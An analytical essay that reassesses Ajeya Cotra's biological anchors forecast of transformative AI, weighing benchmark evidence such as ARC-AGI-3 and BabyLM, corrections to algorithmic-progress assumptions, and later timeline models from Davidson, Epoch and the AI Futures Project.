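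This is one of the few cases where two anchors lead to different predictions about a system far short of transformative AI. Suppose a reader in 2020 saw a 95% chance that nobody would demonstrate the skill by 2022 if it cost $200 million, and a 60% chance if it cost $3 million. The lack of a demonstration would then raise the odds of the higher cost over the lower one by a factor of about 1.6. The factor can't be much larger, because few developers were trying to demonstrate the skill.

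Training Grok 4 took more than twenty times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP in Cotra's estimate, even without allowing for better algorithms. If developers seriously attempted this kind of training today and failed, a lack of compute would not explain the failure, so the result would count against her formula.

Developers would also need suitable data, which the price does not include. The formula requires about 65 billion training examples, each an hour of learning something new, for a total of more than seven million years of play. AI Futures Project points out that a billion different video games do not exist. Developers would have to generate games automatically, unless practice on a limited number carries over to the rest.

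### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

One result that would have changed Cotra's mind was a model that trained on several video games and then quickly learned a new one. The closest public test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve all of the games.

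When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, at 0.50%. The same model had a time horizon of about twelve hours on METR's software tasks, so a long time horizon did not mean that it could quickly learn something unfamiliar. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way.

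At Epoch's fivefold annual rate, training compute would have little more than doubled in six months, which is not enough to explain such a large rise. The improvement probably came mostly from what developers trained their models to do and how they ran them. This suggests that a lack of suitable training held back the earlier models more than a lack of compute did.

The score is still not the observation Cotra described, because her example involved hours of practice at a full video game, while these games are much smaller and test learning over a shorter period. She also asked for a model trained on a known set of games, so that an observer could tell how different a new game was. The foundation keeps its test games private, but a developer could train a model on similar games once the foundation had published examples.

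The surrounding software also makes a large difference to the score. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long session. Any estimate of how well the model learns by itself therefore depends on whether those features count as part of the model.

Cotra predicted only that meta-learning would not appear in models trained with little compute, so even a perfect score would not refute her. Her framework implies that a developer could train a model to learn video games with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest runs passed that level before Astra's release. Repeating Astra's result with a model whose entire training used a hundredth of that compute would contradict her prediction. Repeating it with about 10^25 FLOP would support her formula.

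### BabyLM and the words in a lifetime

Cotra would also have changed her mind if a model had performed well on language after training on a lifetime's worth of words. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, comes close to testing this. Its main track limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. At the same rate, a person would hear about 250 million words by age 32.

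In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar, understanding of short texts and generalisation. Taken literally, this result meets Cotra's condition with fewer words than she allowed.

But the tests are much easier than the work she had in mind. A model can recognise which of two sentences is grammatical without being able to hold a useful conversation or write a program. Small models trained on little text can match much larger ones on such tests because the larger models' extra knowledge hardly helps.

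Entrants could also use a lot of compute on a small number of words by running a model over the same text many times. In Cotra's formula, each pass uses as much compute as new text of the same length. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Hu and colleagues found a strong relationship between the FLOP an entry used and its average score. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes in the 2025 competition. BabyLM's early results show that developers can partly replace data with compute, which helps if text runs short but doesn't lower the compute requirement.

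To support the lifetime anchor, a model would have to learn from few words in few passes over them. A person who read three tokens per second without stopping until the age of 32 would read about three billion tokens. Running a brain-sized model over that much text once would take 10^16 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. If the model could then use language as well as an educated adult, Cotra's formula would overestimate the number of training examples needed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

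## Has the 2050s forecast been refuted, and is the method at fault?

No event has contradicted the forecast. Transformative AI had not arrived by late 2026, and Cotra had given it only a small chance of arriving so soon. Many forecasters now expect it around 2030, and they may have better reasons than she had, but their forecasts can't show that her median of about 2050 was wrong, because they are predictions rather than observations.

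Even if transformative AI arrived in the next few years, it would not strictly refute Cotra's 2020 model, which gave about a 10% chance of arrival by 2031. Arrival by then would favor a forecaster who had given 50% over Cotra by a likelihood ratio of five. If it had not arrived by then, the evidence would favor Cotra by a ratio of only 1.8.

In December 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, asking readers to dispute his low opinion of Open Philanthropy's forecasts. One commenter compared his record with Cotra's, guessing that her 2020 median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone would have been about 2056. Yudkowsky had never published a median, but a bet from 2017 and a post from 2022, both half-joking, implied 2028 to 2030. The commenter would judge Yudkowsky to have done better if such an AI arrives before 2037 and Cotra if it arrives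 later, and put the chance of arrival by 2037 at 55%.

The dividing line between 2028 and 2056 depends on how one scores errors. If errors are measured in years, it is 2042. If they are measured as ratios of the wait from 2020, it is 2037, because predicting 8 years when the answer is 17 is then as bad as predicting 36. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than making many false claims. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own by attacking long timelines much more often than short ones.

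### What forecasters expect now

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives its date in the title. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI Futures Project's model along with the personal views of two of the project's forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can take over all of a leading company's coding was 2030, and Eli Lifland's overall median was mid-2032. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* reports that everyone it tracked who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

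These forecasters do not rule out the 2050s. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, will still not exist in 2050.

Larger groups of experts give later dates. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts, about the same as Cotra's original median for transformative AI, and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that more than half of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median probability given to that was 80%.

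The condition makes the date earlier than an unconditional median would be. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (80% of 50%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. The definition, however, makes the date later than it would be for transformative AI. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could transform the economy while falling short in a few of them.

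There is also some reason to think the panel's dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a test of reading long passages. But a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that high scores lead to economic change slowly. Experts are too divided for anyone to say that a consensus has refuted the 2050 forecast.

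### One wrong parameter?

Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the structure of Cotra's model held up but one input, her estimate of algorithmic progress, was too low. She put it far below Epoch's estimate of threefold a year. AI improved mainly because developers used more compute, and better methods multiplied the effect of that compute, as she had assumed. He thinks even the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change her estimate. This fits her weights, since the mixture's median is close to the medium-horizon anchor's.

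Alexander says that correcting this input alone would have brought the forecast very close. Whether it would have depends on a second assumption, Cotra's limit on how much compute better algorithms could ever save. For the medium-horizon anchor, the compute requirement halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. In the table, the requirement never falls below this limit, and spending and chip prices follow her original forecasts.

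| Algorithmic progress | Limit on the total saving | Medium-horizon run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every two years | 1,000 times | 2045 |
| 3 times a year | 1,000 times | 2045 |
| 3 times a year | None | 2032 |

A faster rate alone makes no difference, because the saving reaches its limit before 2045 either way. The thirteen-year gain requires removing the limit as well.

Removing the limit on algorithmic progress is reasonable. At threefold a year, algorithms had already improved about a thousandfold by late 2026, and there is little reason to expect progress to stop exactly there. But Cotra set the limit for a transformative model, while Epoch measures abilities that AI already has.

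Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the time compute prices take to halve. He also guessed, with two more years of data than she had, that algorithms would improve faster. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the answer changes, might have exposed the problem. It would have had to vary the rate and the limit together to do so.

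### Where 2030 comes from

Alexander bases his corrected date on Davidson's version of the framework. He writes that with Epoch's numbers, this version puts AGI in 2030, which matches "the current vibes". *Takeoff speeds update*, the source of this result, shows that Epoch's numbers account for only part of it.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
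| Epoch's rates for compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is an average over three scenarios. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, in 2026 in the aggressive one and in 2035 in the conservative one.

Crox lowered the compute requirement because of what AI systems could already do in 2024, so his date doesn't show what the biological anchors would have predicted with better economic inputs. Keeping Davidson's original requirement and correcting only the growth rates gives late 2034, which is still much earlier than the 2050s and supports Alexander's view that the growth rates were a serious error. But the last few years of the correction come from changing the compute requirement, which Davidson had taken from the biological anchors.

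The agreement with current opinion is also weak support. Many forecasters use the same trends in compute, so their dates are not independent of the corrected model's. Methods with no theory of AI can also give similar dates, so a matching date is little evidence for the theory behind a forecast. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites annual revenue of about $20 billion for the leading AI companies, growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

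### Guesses about something nobody understands

According to a LessWrong rebuttal to Alexander, the method was unsound whatever its inputs. Averaging several estimates of the same quantity reduces random error, and averaging over different possibilities makes sense when a forecaster understands them but doesn't know which is true. The rebuttal's objection is that Cotra did not understand AI well enough to know whether her list contained the right possibilities.

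The rebuttal cites the evolution anchor as a sign of this, because more than 90% of its computation is in nematodes, which have little to do with how humans evolved. It offers the analogy of an economist who gives a prime minister a growth forecast of 2.5% after allowing for both the second coming of Christ and a gift of alien technology. The effects of the two might cancel out, but the prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

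This is a fair criticism of how Cotra chose her possibilities, but we can't use it to judge how wrong the middle anchors are. The evolution anchor had a weight of only 10%. The neural-network anchors assume that a machine needs as much computation as a brain of similar ability, to within a factor of ten or so, and that assumption doesn't depend on nematodes.

A defender of Cotra's report in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* agreed that this is a weak point. The framework assumes that, at any given time, human-made designs lag behind natural ones by about the same factor across fields. The defender called the evidence for this small and fragile because it comes from one eight-page document. A better case would state which measures to compare, add many more examples and repeat the comparison for the technology of 1950 and 2000. If the gap is similar across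 fields at each date, engineers should have been catching up with nature at a similar speed in every field, which researchers could check with historical records.

The defender still considered the framework a bad way to predict AI timelines, but better than all the others. Another commenter doubted that the best available argument deserves much weight if it is a poor one. People can find poor arguments for almost any date, so finding one for 2050 is nearly as likely if 2050 is wrong as if it is right, and is therefore little evidence for that date. The defender replied that the framework had a "medium" probability of being a generally good way to think about the subject, even if many details were wrong.

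That reply is more convincing for the economic half of the framework than for the biological half, because Cotra's forecast of raw compute had a good record up to 2025, while the comparison with brains has no record of similar quality.

Yudkowsky's main concern was Open Philanthropy's decisions, because he believed its long timelines determined where money went and kept better judgements from being heard. The defender agreed that the organisation's median in 2020 was about thirty years away, but doubted that this greatly affected grants for technical research, because funders can have more influence if AI comes soon. Another commenter noted that Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of a more than 10% chance within twenty years was important to his priorities. If these accounts are right, the probability of early arrival influenced grants more than the median did. Yudkowsky answered that conceding a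 10% chance can still do harm if it calms people who ought to be alarmed. This dispute over the forecast's effects does not settle whether it was accurate.

### Test-time compute

Yudkowsky had also predicted that researchers would find new ways of building AI that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. According to the LessWrong rebuttal, this happened in about 2024, when developers began using much more test-time compute, meaning the computation a model performs while working on an answer. Each earlier GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet AI progress had sped up. On this view, the training compute Cotra was tracking no longer explained the improvement.

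Alexander regards test-time compute as a bend in the trend rather than a new paradigm, and thinks it was too small to matter much over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the rebuttal estimated that it was worth about two years of nearly free progress. With 2020-equivalent compute growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, two years is a factor of about 114, or two of the twelve orders of magnitude. A single gain of that size fits easily into the framework as unusually fast algorithmic progress.

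A lasting change in the rate of improvement would be harder to include, because Cotra's budget for a single training run could no longer be used to estimate a date.

Kokotajlo's comments in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggest how to tell whether the faster growth in time horizons after 2024 is temporary or lasting. Like METR, he thought the rapid increase in reinforcement learning might explain it. If so, growth should fall back towards its long-run rate, because companies could not sustain that increase once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute. In December 2025 he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By the autumn of 2026 it had not appeared, and time horizons were reportedly still doubling about twice as fast as the long-run rate. This is mild evidence for a lasting change, although AI's growing help with research could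 produce the same pattern and the recent measurements are noisy.

Test-time compute fits Yudkowsky's prediction only loosely, because it did not replace neural networks or gradient descent. Alexander credits him with a broader argument that did better. On this argument, either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find new ones before the 2050s. Evidence for either possibility supports the argument, so only a long delay can count against it.

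### When is a correction legitimate?

People who think Cotra's date was too late disagree about why. Alexander blames algorithmic progress. The defender in Yudkowsky's discussion mainly blames her for leaving out AI systems that speed up research before transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo blames her compute requirements, and by adjusting her inputs he reached a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why the framework's users don't admit that they start from intuition and "hunt around for parameters" they like, if the same framework can produce either 2030 or 2050.

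His question applies to any forecast built from several assumptions. If the date is wrong, at least one assumption is wrong, but the date doesn't show which. In the medium-horizon calculation, threefold algorithmic progress without a limit gives 2032. So does leaving Cotra's algorithmic progress unchanged and dividing the requirement by somewhat more than 10,000. Knowing only that 2032 was correct would not show which correction was right.

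A correction is legitimate if the evidence for the new value would convince someone who didn't know how it changed the forecast date. The change to algorithmic progress largely passes this test. Epoch estimated how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, which requires no opinion about transformative AI. Cotra had also said in advance that this was her least researched input, so Alexander didn't have to look for a convenient assumption to blame afterwards.

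The commenter on Alexander's article who raised the question of social pressure suspected that the evidence mattered less than it seems to, because if Cotra had initially assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter noted that none of her 2022 reasons for earlier dates was a straightforward increase in algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, which left her little freedom, and that even rounding its result up would have given too late a date.

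Neither of them can know what she would have done. But her 2022 changes raise a practical problem, because a forecaster who corrects one known error should also correct the others, whichever way they move the date. Starting from the 2032 result, her correction to chip prices and her reading of Chinchilla nearly cancel out. Shortening the effective horizon from three hours to 32 seconds then brings the run forward to about 2029. The change is only three and a half years because growth in compute and better algorithms together now shrink the gap by a factor of about five each year. As long as that pace continues, the forecast is less sensitive to the remaining choices than it was in 2020.

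The correction also makes the framework easier to test, whereas changes made only to protect a theory usually make it harder to contradict. Cotra originally gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. With threefold algorithmic progress, no limit and her original distribution of requirements, the chance that someone could afford the training run by then is roughly 60%. If transformative AI arrived soon after it became affordable, its absence by 2036 would be about twice as likely under her original forecast as under the corrected one.

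The corrected model gives a better estimate than the original because it uses better measurements. It doesn't show that transformative AI will arrive around 2030, and it can't show that Cotra's biological estimates were right.

### Davidson's model and partial automation

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach to the compute requirement but also covers weaker systems, forecasting the share of economically valuable tasks that AI could perform at each level of effective compute. In his central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to full automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and the first two bring AI to 20% of tasks. In the model, AI that can do some research tasks also speeds up the development of chips and algorithms, so the remaining automation happens sooner.

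The model therefore predicts economic signs before full automation. Once AI can do a substantial share of tasks, the people who control large budgets recognize its value and investment rises sharply. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts Davidson's forecast at about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. If AI stayed near the 20% level for a decade, his central forecast would be wrong, whatever happened later.

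Davidson's original figures imply that 1% automation would take about 10^30 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox put the most capable systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousandth of that. If those systems could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, as he estimated, the original compute requirement was too high.

Crox based the estimate partly on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. In November 2024, models given a comparable amount of time scored about as well as human researchers did in roughly four hours, at about a tenth of the cost. This result is evidence of useful ability, which is the right kind of evidence for his correction. But a score on selected tasks is a poor measure of the share of a researcher's job that AI can do, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

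Davidson counts a task as automatable if companies would find it profitable to automate and could make the necessary changes within a year. Companies may take longer in practice, so slow adoption would not contradict his forecast of what AI can do. It would, however, delay the investment and research gains that drive the rest of his model.

### A requirement without biology

The AI Futures model still uses effective compute but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much of it AI needs. Its developers think benchmark performance had become better evidence by 2025. They extrapolate METR's time horizons, choose the horizon that an "automated coder" would need, and convert it into a compute requirement. An automated coder is AI that could replace all the programmers on a leading company's AI project. Later stages cover AI that matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting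 experiments, and then superintelligence.

| Model | How it sets the compute requirement | What it predicts on the way | Date for its main milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Biological anchors | Spending, chip prices, algorithmic progress | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Biological anchors | Share of tasks AI can do, rising investment | About 2040 |
| GATE, from Epoch AI | Biological anchors | Growing automation and its effect on research | 2034 |
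| AI Futures, December 2025 | METR's time horizons | Time horizons, faster software research | 2030 to 2032 |

The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Forecasts that replace the biological anchors also leave plenty of room for judgement. According to METR, the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's simpler model, and changing just one of the 33 can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Present data can't show which is true, because a steady trend and one that is just beginning to speed up look almost the same at first.

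The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates by rethinking its model. Its December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the version published with AI 2027 in April. The project attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. It had not properly allowed for research getting harder as it advances, and had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could take over all coding. Cotra's rethinking in 2022 moved her dates earlier instead.

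Evidence can correct their model sooner than hers. Kokotajlo wrote in advance that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would support shorter timelines, while growth of twofold or less would support longer ones. He also wanted regular measurements of coding uplift, or how much faster programmers work with AI. AI Futures Project concedes that it overestimated uplift for early 2025 in AI 2027, because it had not yet seen a METR study in which AI tools slowed developers down. It thinks uplift reached roughly the predicted level by late 2025, but remains very unsure of its size. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, because both the model and the evidence had improved.
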